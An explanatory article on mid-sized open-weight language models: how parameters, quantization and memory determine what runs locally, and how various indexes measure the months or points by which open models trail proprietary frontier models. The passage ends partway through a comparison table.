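# Mid-sized open-weight AI models, the frontier, and the balance between local and cloud AI

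## Model size, open weights and what "local" means

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The most capable models, known as frontier models, are currently proprietary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others run them in data centres and sell access over the internet. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model as a file, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run. Some of these models need a very large server, but mid-sized ones fit on one graphics card or workstation. As mid-sized models improve, people disagree about how close they have come to the frontier and whether they could take over much of the work that now goes to data centres. Part of the disagreement comes from loose use of the words "open", "medium", "local" and "behind", so their definitions come first.

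### Parameters and open weights

A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Running the trained model, called inference, means passing text through a long series of multiplications by those numbers, which stay fixed. For practical purposes, the file of parameters is the model. Anyone with a copy can run it offline, even if the developer later withdraws the original.

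The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* uses "open weights" to describe models whose developers make the trained parameters available for download. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, uses nearly the same definition.

Open-weight is a weaker condition than open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Licences also vary. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has a permissive licence that allows commercial use, while Kimi K3, a much larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a stricter one. The software developer Simon Willison notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) that a company that sells access to models and takes in over $20 million in a year needs a separate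 agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. This matters mainly to hosting companies and hardly affects anyone running the model in-house.

### Dense models and mixtures of experts

Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, is a convenient example because its design is simple and well documented. It has 27 billion parameters and is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter to produce each token. Alibaba has since released a successor, Qwen4 35B A3B.

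Most large open models instead use a design called a mixture of experts. The developer splits most of the parameters into blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. VentureBeat's *Alibaba's new open source Qwen3.5 Medium models offer Sonnet 4.5 performance* describes Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts and uses nine for each token, eight that the router picks and one that is always on. The model's name gives both its total parameters (35 billion) and the number active for each token (3 billion).

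Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, because any expert may be needed for the next token and all of them have to be available. Active parameters mostly determine speed, because the hardware must read each one from memory once to produce a token for a single user. At 4 bits per parameter, a dense 27-billion-parameter model requires reading 13.5 GB per token, so a card that reads 1,000 GB a second cannot exceed about 74 tokens a second by this method. A model with 3 billion active parameters requires reading only 1.5 GB per token, which raises the limit ninefold. Real speeds are lower in both cases. Data centres partly overcome the limit by batching, which uses each read from memory for many users' requests.

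Models with similar total parameter counts can therefore differ widely in how many parameters they use per token. *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists Ling-3.0-flash-VL at 124 billion parameters with 5.5 billion active, and Mistral Medium 3.5 at 128 billion, all active. They need about the same memory, but the Mistral model does about 23 times as much arithmetic per token.

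Published speeds roughly fit this picture. Sebastian Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites figures from the makers of Step 3.5 Flash, which has 11 billion active parameters. They report 100 tokens a second, against 33 for DeepSeek V3.2, which has 37 billion active parameters. Some of that difference arises because Step 3.5 Flash also predicts several tokens at once.

Neither number is a reliable guide to capability. Alibaba Cloud reports that the dense Qwen3.6-27B beats its own 397-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, released earlier in the year, on all the major coding benchmarks. The company is comparing its own products, but it had little reason to make the larger one look worse.

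### How much memory a model needs

A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Developers usually publish parameters at 16 bits, so a model with 27 billion of them takes 54 GB, more than any ordinary consumer graphics card holds. Quantization shrinks the model by rounding each parameter to fit in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model takes about 14 GB.

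Real files are somewhat bigger. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so quantization software groups the parameters into small blocks, stores a scale factor for each block, and keeps the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. *Qwen3.8*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes quantized models and the software to run them, lists the memory needed in practice.

| Bits per parameter | By arithmetic | Unsloth's requirement |
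|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | 56 GB |
| 8 | 27 GB | 31 GB |
| 6 | 20 GB | 24 GB |
| 4 | 14 GB | 17–19 GB |
| 3 | 10 GB | 13–16 GB |
| 2 | 7 GB | 11–13 GB |

A 4-bit version fits on a graphics card or a Mac with 24 GB of memory. If a model is too large for the card, the software can move part of it to ordinary memory or disk, but the model then runs much more slowly.

On the day Qwen3.8-27B came out, the founder of Atomic Chat, an app for running models locally, compared 36 quantized files from several publishers on one machine to see how much the rounding changed the model's output. The test measured how often each file ranked the same next token first as the 16-bit original did. A 13.8 GB file agreed 92.4% of the time and an 8.5 GB file 76.3%, while above about 25 GB the choice of file made no visible difference. The founder was promoting some of those files, though the post also names sizes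 at which competitors' files did better. These percentages don't directly measure success at a task, since many disagreements will be between two equally good words, but a single bad choice in a job of several hundred steps can spoil the rest. On this evidence, quantizing to 4 bits seems to reduce accuracy modestly, and going below 3 seems to lose too much to justify the smaller file for a model of this size.

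The parameters are not the only thing in memory. As a model processes text it stores intermediate results for each token, so that it does not have to recompute them for every new one. This store, the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the model, publishes enough detail to work out its size. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers keep a growing cache. Each of these stores two sets of numbers per token (keys and values), each set consisting of 4 groups of 256 numbers, at 2 bytes a number:

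16 layers × 2 × 4 × 256 × 2 bytes = 65,536 bytes, or about 64 KB per token.

The model accepts up to 262,144 tokens, close to 400 pages. Filling that window takes about 17 GB of memory, more than the parameters take at 4-bit precision. Only one in four of the model's 64 layers uses full attention. If they all did, filling the window would take 69 GB. Raschka, discussing an earlier Qwen model with the same mix of layers, explains that the designers keep some full-attention layers because the others are worse at retrieving specific content from earlier in the text.

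On a 24 GB card, a 4-bit copy that occupies 18 GB leaves room for at most about 90,000 tokens of cache, which is plenty for many purposes. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examined traffic on OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to hundreds of hosted models. The average input was about 6,000 tokens, but programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000, and inputs were growing fast.

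Anyone may download Kimi K3, just as they may a 27-billion-parameter open model, but almost nobody can run it at home. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, with the router choosing 16 of 896 experts for each token. At 4 bits per parameter that comes to 1.4 TB, and Willison put the actual download at 1.56 TB. Holding it would take 65 graphics cards of 24 GB each, before any cache. There is no easy way left to shrink it, because Moonshot trained the model to run at 4 bits and publishes it that way. Harsher compression is possible. Unsloth has compressed Qwen3.8's largest sibling, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, from 4.9 TB to 397 GB by using little more than one bit per parameter, but it still recommends at least 450 GB of memory.

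### What counts as mid-sized

There is no agreed meaning of "medium". Two of the most useful sources of data on open models draw the lines in different places.

| Source | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 4–40 billion | 40–150 billion | over 150 billion |
| OpenRouter (Aubakirova and colleagues) | under 15 billion | 15–70 billion | 70 billion or more |

Qwen3.8-27B is small by the first scheme and medium by the second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025 with 117 billion parameters, is medium by the first and large by the second. Reporters use the terms even more loosely. *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open-weights MoE performers*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, applies "medium-size" to models of 27, 35 and 122 billion parameters. So a finding that medium models are gaining users and a finding that medium models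 trail the frontier by a certain number of points may cover entirely different models.

Here, "mid-sized" means an open-weight model with about 15 to 150 billion total parameters. Both limits come from hardware. When OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models, Willison (2025) quoted Artificial Analysis's verdict that the 20-billion-parameter version was the most intelligent model that could run on a consumer graphics card, and the 120-billion-parameter version the most intelligent that could run on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre card with 80 GB of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, a 150-billion-parameter model takes up 75 GB, about the most an H100 can hold. Models below 15 billion parameters are also useful, and many run on phones and thin laptops, but few people propose them as substitutes for frontier models.

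Mid-sized models vary widely in the hardware they need. At the small end, a 27-billion-parameter model runs on a gaming graphics card. At the large end is Qwen3-Coder-Next, with 80 billion parameters. The version Raschka ran locally needs 51 GB of memory, which requires a well-equipped workstation or an expensive laptop.

### Local, on-premises and cloud

Strictly, local use means running a model on the user's own device. On-premises use means running it on an organisation's own servers, which its staff share. For example, Dell lists a server built around Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips as compatible with Kimi K3. Cloud use means running the model on a provider's data-centre machines. Most cloud customers pay by the token and send requests through an API, which lets one program call another. Some rent a whole machine and load the weights themselves, which gives them more control but is still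 cloud use.

"Open-weight" and "local" mean different things, though people often treat them as synonyms. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* counts ten companies that sell API access to the model, even though it fits on a desktop. Alibaba Cloud offers the earlier Qwen3.6-35B-A3B both as a free download and as a paid service under another name. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, Willison found seven providers already selling access to it on OpenRouter.

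Open-weight models don't always run locally, which affects how to read adoption statistics. Mozilla reports that eight, or close to eight, of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026, measured by tokens, were open-weight. Every one of those tokens went through a hosted service, so the figure is evidence that open models are popular but not that people are leaving the cloud. OpenRouter's data also exclude models running on people's own machines. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that total use of small models may have grown while their share on the platform fell. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post from Mozilla.ai, makes the same objection more forcefully, though it also promotes a tool for tracking local use.

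### Three claims

Someone who says that open models have caught up may mean any of three things.

One claim is that the best open-weight models, whatever their size, are near the frontier. Mozilla says, "Open models caught up on capability and price." *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for releasing powerful open models in tiers according to their risk, describes open models as catching up within a few months. Such statements are based on models like Kimi K3.

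Another claim is that mid-sized models are near the frontier. The VentureBeat headline about Qwen3.5 comes close to this, but it compares the model with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was already about five months old.

The last claim is a prediction that open models are so good that users will leave the cloud and run AI on their own machines. Good open models would not necessarily cause that move. If Kimi K3 equalled the best proprietary model tomorrow, that would not help someone with a 24 GB graphics card, because the model would not fit. Even if a 27-billion-parameter model equalled the best proprietary model, plenty of people might still rent it from one of ten providers because renting was cheaper or easier. The prediction could also come partly true even if the claim about mid-sized models is false. If most everyday work does not need a frontier model, people could do that work at home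 with a model well behind the frontier.

### Lag and score gap

"Behind" can refer to time or to points. The lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. The score gap is the difference between the two models on the same date and the same version of a test. When progress is steady, they are related simply:

score gap = points the frontier gains per year × lag in years.

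If the frontier rises 14 points a year on some index and open models follow four months later, the gap is 14 × 4/12, or about 5 points. If progress then doubles to 28 points a year and open models stay four months behind, the gap grows to about 9 points. Judged by scores, the open models appear to be falling further behind, even though their lag in time hasn't changed. If the gap had stayed at 5 points, the lag would have halved to about two months.

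The gap can therefore widen while open models remain four months behind, and an advocate can cite whichever measure suits their case. Someone choosing a model today should consider the gap, or more exactly whether the cheaper model is good enough for the job. The lag is more useful for estimating when a given ability will be free to download.

Another difficulty is that researchers can measure lag only after an open model has caught up. Open models have not yet matched the newest frontier scores, so the lag for those scores is known only to be at least the time elapsed since they were set. An average over completed matches omits these cases, and because the slowest cases are the most likely to be missing, the average tends to make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

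## How far the best open-weight models trail the frontier

Since 2024, the best open-weight model has usually been two to six months behind the best proprietary one, and most averages are about four months. Researchers get different figures because they use different indexes, apply different standards for "caught up", and disagree about which proprietary models to count. There is much weaker evidence for some researchers' finding that the lag is shrinking fast enough to disappear soon. All these studies cover open models of any size, and the best recent ones are far too big to run on a workstation.

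### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, puts models from different years on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). (It tracks models that fit on consumer hardware in a separate study.) A simple average of test scores would not work, because models from 2023 and 2026 have rarely taken the same tests. The benchmarks of 2023 are now too easy to separate good models, and the models of 2023 would score near zero on many current ones. Epoch instead fits a statistical model to all the benchmark scores it has. The fit gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, so that

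expected score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at zero. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50% on it. This makes it possible to compare two models that have no tests in common, as long as other models link the two sets of tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

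In October 2025, Epoch compared the best open and proprietary models since January 2023. Open models lagged by an average of 3.5 months (three in Epoch's headline), with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The intervals are wide partly because the gap varied a lot. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best proprietary model for several weeks in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

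Epoch repeated the exercise for January 1 to May 28, 2026, with a somewhat different method. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open model available and found the most recent date on which the best proprietary model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Over the period, the lag averaged four months and the score gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. Epoch describes this as slightly larger than the earlier gap. The increase is weak evidence that open models are falling behind, because four months is well inside the October interval and the averaging method changed.

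The two numbers from May, a gap of 8 ECI points and a lag of four months, look inconsistent at first. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering). At that rate, an 8-point gap should correspond to a lag of about seven months.

Most of the difference comes from what Epoch counts as catching up. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch resamples its benchmark data many times and refits the index each time. An open model counts as level with an older proprietary model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these refits. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on April 20, 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so on the central estimates Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. But both scores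 are uncertain by more than 2 points. If the two models count as level, Epoch measures the lag from the next proprietary model that was clearly better, which makes the lag shorter.

When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. At 14 points a year, six months is 7 points, which is close to the 8-point gap Epoch measured. The 8-point gap is therefore better quoted with the six-month lag, and the four-month lag with a note that it allows for a margin of error. That margin also makes it easier for an open model with less data to count as having caught up, because its score is less certain.

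Epoch's data from September 1 show how much the gap depends on the date. In mid-July the best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 152.0, more than 10 points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. The release of Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, cut the gap by about half. Mozilla puts the gap at five points on September 1 and says it "resets every release cycle". By then Kimi K3 trailed only models from OpenAI and Anthropic in Epoch's table. It was ahead of every model from Google, xAI and Meta, though it led Google's best by only a fraction of a point.

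The lag also depends on which proprietary models are included. The first to exceed Kimi K3's score was GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and more expensive version of GPT-5.4, released on March 5. Epoch's table lists Kimi K3's release date as July 16, 133 days later. Without the "Pro" versions, the first was GPT-5.5, released on April 23, and the lag is 84 days.

### Lag on the day of release

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time, unlike the same firm's better-known Intelligence Index, whose tests change between versions. For each major open model, Raschka looked back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. He made no allowance for uncertainty, so his method resembles Epoch's stricter one.

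| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 |

When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days since. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, against 368 for the proprietary leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model, was thus about three months ahead of Ergo and about three months behind the frontier.

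An open model's lag behind the frontier is smallest at release, then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. If a new leading open model appears every two months and each is three months behind at release, the lag averages about four months. This may explain part of the difference between Raschka's recent figures for Kimi and Epoch's averages.

In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) made a similar calculation using a single version of the Intelligence Index, 4.1, for models of all dates. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But the newly released Claude Fable 5 scored 60, so the frontier had moved 9 points in those few months, which the lag alone does not show.

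Proprietary models now routinely overtake one another. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year from March 2023, and that the longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. So when an open model takes three or four months to match the leading proprietary model, another proprietary model has usually taken the lead by then.

### Does the lag halve with each era?

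Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that no single index suits all years, because developers optimize for each benchmark until it stops distinguishing between models. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own tests. On their account, an era begins when a leading company finds a new way to make models more useful. Competitors then work out what it did, partly by distillation (training on the leading model's outputs), and the gap closes until the next breakthrough.

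For each era, they picked a set of benchmarks and ran most of the tests themselves. They set the era's best result on each benchmark to 100, scaled the other results to match, and took the unweighted average. They then measured how long open models took to pass the era's first important proprietary model.

| Era | Benchmarks include | Proprietary model | Open model that caught up | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
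| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | School maths (GSM8K), short programs (HumanEval), trivia (TriviaQA), multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17–20 months |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | Competition maths (AIME), expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic, from 2025 | Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1), web research (BrowseComp-Plus), banking support (τ³-banking), software engineering (DeepSWE) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
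| | | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The range for the first era comes from release dates. Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, nearly 20 months after ChatGPT launched with GPT-3.5 and just under 17 months after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The starting gap shrank as well. Llama 2 70B, the first open model that the paper considers close to the frontier, scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. At the start of the reasoning era, DeepSeek-R1 was 12.1 points behind the frontier. The paper concludes from this that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era, and calls the trend "remarkably consistent".

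Three closing times give only two ratios, and both depend on judgement calls. With 17 months for the first era and Opus 4.5 for the third, the second closing time is 50% of the first and the third is 56% of the second, which does look like halving. With 20 months and GPT-5.2, the ratios are 43% and 71%. The authors also chose the eras, models and benchmarks, and they say that picking the top model is subjective and that they chose benchmarks by "personal taste and popularity".

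Other indexes give a shorter gap for the middle era than SemiAnalysis does. Raschka's 130-day lag for DeepSeek-R1 starts on September 12, 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview, so on his index R1 had caught up with o1-preview when it launched in January 2025, 4.3 months later. Epoch also scores R1 above o1-preview, at 139.7 to 135.8. SemiAnalysis has R1 falling short and counts the gap as closed only in late May, after 8.5 months, when DeepSeek released an improved version. If the gap was 4.3 months instead, the sequence becomes one large drop followed by no improvement.

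Even the large drop is uncertain. Epoch scores Llama 2 70B at 113.6, about the same as the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, although a later version did better. But on SemiAnalysis's four tests, Llama 2 scored little more than half as high as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Faster progress could also shorten closing times even if open models stayed the same number of points behind. Epoch finds that the frontier rose by 6 ECI points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 a year after reasoning models arrived. A model 8 points behind would need 16 months to cover that distance at the old pace and about seven at the new one. In SemiAnalysis's own data, the average interval between releases by the leading companies also fell, from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third.

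Finally, an open-weight model can pass the first model of an era and still trail the frontier. Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5 on April 20, 2026, but three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which is more than 10 ECI points above Kimi K2.6. The paper's cycle of a jump at the frontier followed by imitation seems plausible, and it fits Epoch's finding that the gap keeps opening and closing. I put much less weight on the halving.

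### What a four-month lag means in task length

An index point has no obvious practical meaning, so Mozilla also expressed the gap in hours of work. It used data from METR, an organisation that tests how capable and dangerous AI models are. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each one. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

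Mozilla fitted trends to these horizons and found open models 4.4 months behind. It put the doubling time for proprietary models at 5.5 months. Together these figures imply a ratio of task lengths:

2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

The best proprietary model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model could. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, which would put the best open model at about 7 hours.

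The ratio depends heavily on the doubling time, which METR has since revised. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If the lag is still 4.4 months, the ratio becomes 2^(4.4 ÷ 3.6), or about 2.3, and the gap in task length would be wider than before. If the ratio had stayed at 1.74, the lag would have shrunk to 2.9 months. Only new tests of open models on METR's current tasks could settle which happened.

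The revision also changes whether the gap is forecast to close or widen. Mozilla estimated that the horizons of open models double every 3.9 months. At that pace, open models would catch up in about eleven months if proprietary horizons doubled every 5.5 months, but would slowly fall further behind if they doubled every 3.6 months. Because the 3.9 and 3.6 figures come from different analyses, the comparison is more a reason to doubt that open models will catch up on that schedule than a reason to believe they will fall behind.

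Mozilla calls its calculation a "simplified reproduction", and there is little data behind it for the longest tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The lower end is below the 7 hours that the fit implies for an open model. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

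ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that affected all models equally would change the horizons in hours but not the ratio between those of open and proprietary models.

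Mozilla's fit does not support its claim that either kind of model will do for work under eight hours and neither for work over twelve. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of its 12-hour tasks. Success falls gradually with task length, so the better model should have an advantage on shorter tasks as well. The French site Numerama applies the 4.4-month figure even more broadly. The headline of its article *La course aux modèles les plus puissants s'intensifie* (Baba Aissa, 2026) gives 4.4 months as the gap between open-source models and the AI giants in general, without mentioning software tasks.

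### A prediction for December 3, 2026

In June 2026, Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, examined a chart circulating on Twitter that showed how many months behind open models were on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero on December 3, 2026. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) made that date his headline and jokingly advised readers to cash in their pensions.

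Dborin then repeated the analysis on all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis made available. The average lag across them barely changed, staying at just under five months for the whole period. The big exception was the coding index, on which open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. On most other measures, the lag had grown moderately. He concluded that open models appear either about to catch up or permanently five months behind, depending on the measure chosen.

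The flat average is more trustworthy than the line that reaches zero, but it counts some tests more than once. Four of the 18 measures, including the Intelligence Index, are themselves composites, and others are near-duplicates, such as two sets of AIME problems and two versions of Terminal-Bench.

On December 3 itself, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind. He used the Progress Index, so his result does not strictly test a line drawn through the Intelligence Index. Still, a three-month lag on a broad index from the same firm makes it unlikely that the gap had closed. Straight-line extrapolation was always doubtful here, because extending the line past December would put open models ahead of the frontier by a growing margin, and nothing about how companies copy each other's advances suggests that would happen.

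The starting date can matter as much as the measure. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. IT之家's *Mozilla发布2026开源AI报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the first edition of Mozilla's study, gives the gap there as 8.04% in January 2024 and 0.5% in August 2024. Open models were roughly level in February 2025, after DeepSeek-R1's release, and 3.3% behind in March 2026. Mozilla announced in July 2026 that the gap had "narrowed to just 3%", which was true compared with January 2024, but the gap was wider than in August 2024 or February 2025.

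### Unreleased models and public tests

All these lags run from one public release to another. Companies finish models well before they release them, and never release some of them. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos, which they assume was in mid-February 2026, and the release of Claude Fable 5. They use these figures to argue that long delays are not new and so cannot explain why closing times have fallen.

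However, the delays before release affect the size of the lag. If a proprietary model is finished 114 days before its release, an open model that matches it four months after release arrives nearly eight months after the proprietary model was finished. The open model's developer also needs some time between training and release, so the gap between the two models' completion dates is smaller. These delays don't matter to someone choosing among available models, but they matter a good deal for estimating how far ahead the leading companies' own researchers are.

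Epoch says its estimate may be too low for two reasons: the missing private models, and the tendency of open models to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, than on public ones. Epoch thinks developers of open models may be optimising harder for the public tests. Cloutier and colleagues have a similar worry about their own composite, since a developer can build training exercises that closely imitate a public benchmark. They report that Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on the composite, but that SemiAnalysis still prefers Fable for its daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around the model.

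Measurement errors make the gap between open models and the frontier look too small in some cases and too large in others. Mozilla points out that Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as deployed systems with fallbacks, so another model may answer some requests. Those scores describe the product a customer gets and may understate the main model's ability. Epoch warned in October 2025 that it lacked enough results to score several recent open models, which probably made the gap look too large at the time. A general index also averages over fields with very different lags, such as cybersecurity and visual reasoning.

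## How far mid-sized models trail the frontier

Mid-sized models, which fit on one graphics card or workstation, reach the frontier's level later than the giant open models do. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the leading mid-sized models have mostly been five to eight months behind the frontier at release. Epoch AI's index puts some of them nearly a year behind. The lag has gone up and down since early 2025 without a clear trend.

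### Epoch's 2025 study of gaming cards

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how long open models that fit on a single gaming graphics card take to match the best models' performance. It capped the open models at about 28 billion parameters for the older generation of cards and about 40 billion for the newer one, which includes Nvidia's RTX 5090. Some of the progress it measured therefore came from cards that can hold larger models rather than from better models.

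Epoch estimated that these models trailed the best proprietary ones by 6 to 12 months. It compared them on four measures: GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions; MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects; the version of the Intelligence Index then in use; and LMArena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena.

Its data put the best models of summer 2025 near the lower end of that range. EXAONE 4.0 32B, which LG AI Research released on July 15, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond and 82% on MMLU-Pro. OpenAI's o1 had passed both scores 7.3 months earlier. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 followed two weeks later and was 5.9 months behind on the Intelligence Index and 7.8 months behind on LMArena. That October, Epoch published an estimate of 3.5 months for open models of any size. Limiting models to those that fit on a gaming card added roughly three to eight months to the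 lag.

The same model can be at either end of the range, depending on the benchmark. Google's Gemma 3 27B, released in March 2025, scored 1,363 on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached that level 4.6 months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, Gemma scored 43%, which Claude 3 Opus had beaten more than a year earlier.

Epoch warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The Gemma figures show that using human votes instead of exam questions does not solve this. Developers can also train a model to write in a way that voters like, and of the four measures, human votes gave Gemma 3 the shortest lag.

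### The 27-billion-parameter models of 2026

By April 2026, two small open models had matched GPT-5 at its lower reasoning settings, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5 on its medium setting for how much to reason before answering. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, the same as GPT-5 on low.

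By then the frontier had advanced to 57, a score shared by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4. Qwen3.5 27B was 15 points behind, while the best open model of any size, GLM-5.1, was only 6 points behind.

The two models also reached equal averages with different strengths. Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 (medium) by 55 to 46 on the firm's composite of agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to work through a task in many steps, but it did much worse on factual recall.

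Qwen3.5 can help show how much of the 15-point gap comes from model size, because Alibaba released it in eight sizes and Artificial Analysis tested all of them. *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) covers the four smallest.

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Intelligence Index, March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | all | 9 |
| 2 billion | all | 16 |
| 4 billion | all | 27 |
| 9 billion | all | 32 |
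| 27 billion | all | 42 |
| 35 billion | 3 billion | 37 |
| 122 billion | 10 billion | 42 |
| 397 billion | 17 billion | 45 |

On this index, going from 9 to 27 billion parameters added 10 points, but going from 27 to 397 billion added only 3. The largest model in Alibaba's open family was still 12 points behind the frontier, so only 3 of the 15 points between Qwen3.5 27B and the frontier came from keeping the model small enough to fit on one card.

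Qwen3.8-27B came out in August 2026 and scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point below GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, which has 1.7 trillion (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Its predecessor, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 38, according to a commenter on anana_'s Hacker News thread *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*. A 14-point gain between models of the same size is very large for this index.

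Willison also points out that Qwen3.8-27B tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna was one of OpenAI's lighter models, so the tie is useful to anyone choosing between cheap options but doesn't put Qwen3.8-27B at the frontier. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives scores of 57 for Claude Opus 4.8, 58 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and 60 for Kimi K3. Qwen3.8-27B was therefore at least 8 points behind both the best model available and the best open one.

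Artificial Analysis changed its tests between April and August, so the scores of 42 and 52 from those months aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 57 in April and about 51 in June on version 4.1. The same change explains why Qwen3.6 27B, at 38, appears worse than the older Qwen3.5 27B.

### The lag, model by model

Lags avoid this problem because each one compares two models on the same version of the index. Each lag in the table is the number of months between the release of a leading mid-sized model and the release of the earliest proprietary model known to have reached its score. The 2025 scores and dates come from Epoch AI's data.

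| Mid-sized model | Released | Index version | Score | Earliest known proprietary match | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | March 6, 2025 | mid-2025 | 48 | o1 (52), December 5, 2024 | 3.0 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 15, 2025 | mid-2025 | 51 | o1 (52), December 5, 2024 | 7.3 |
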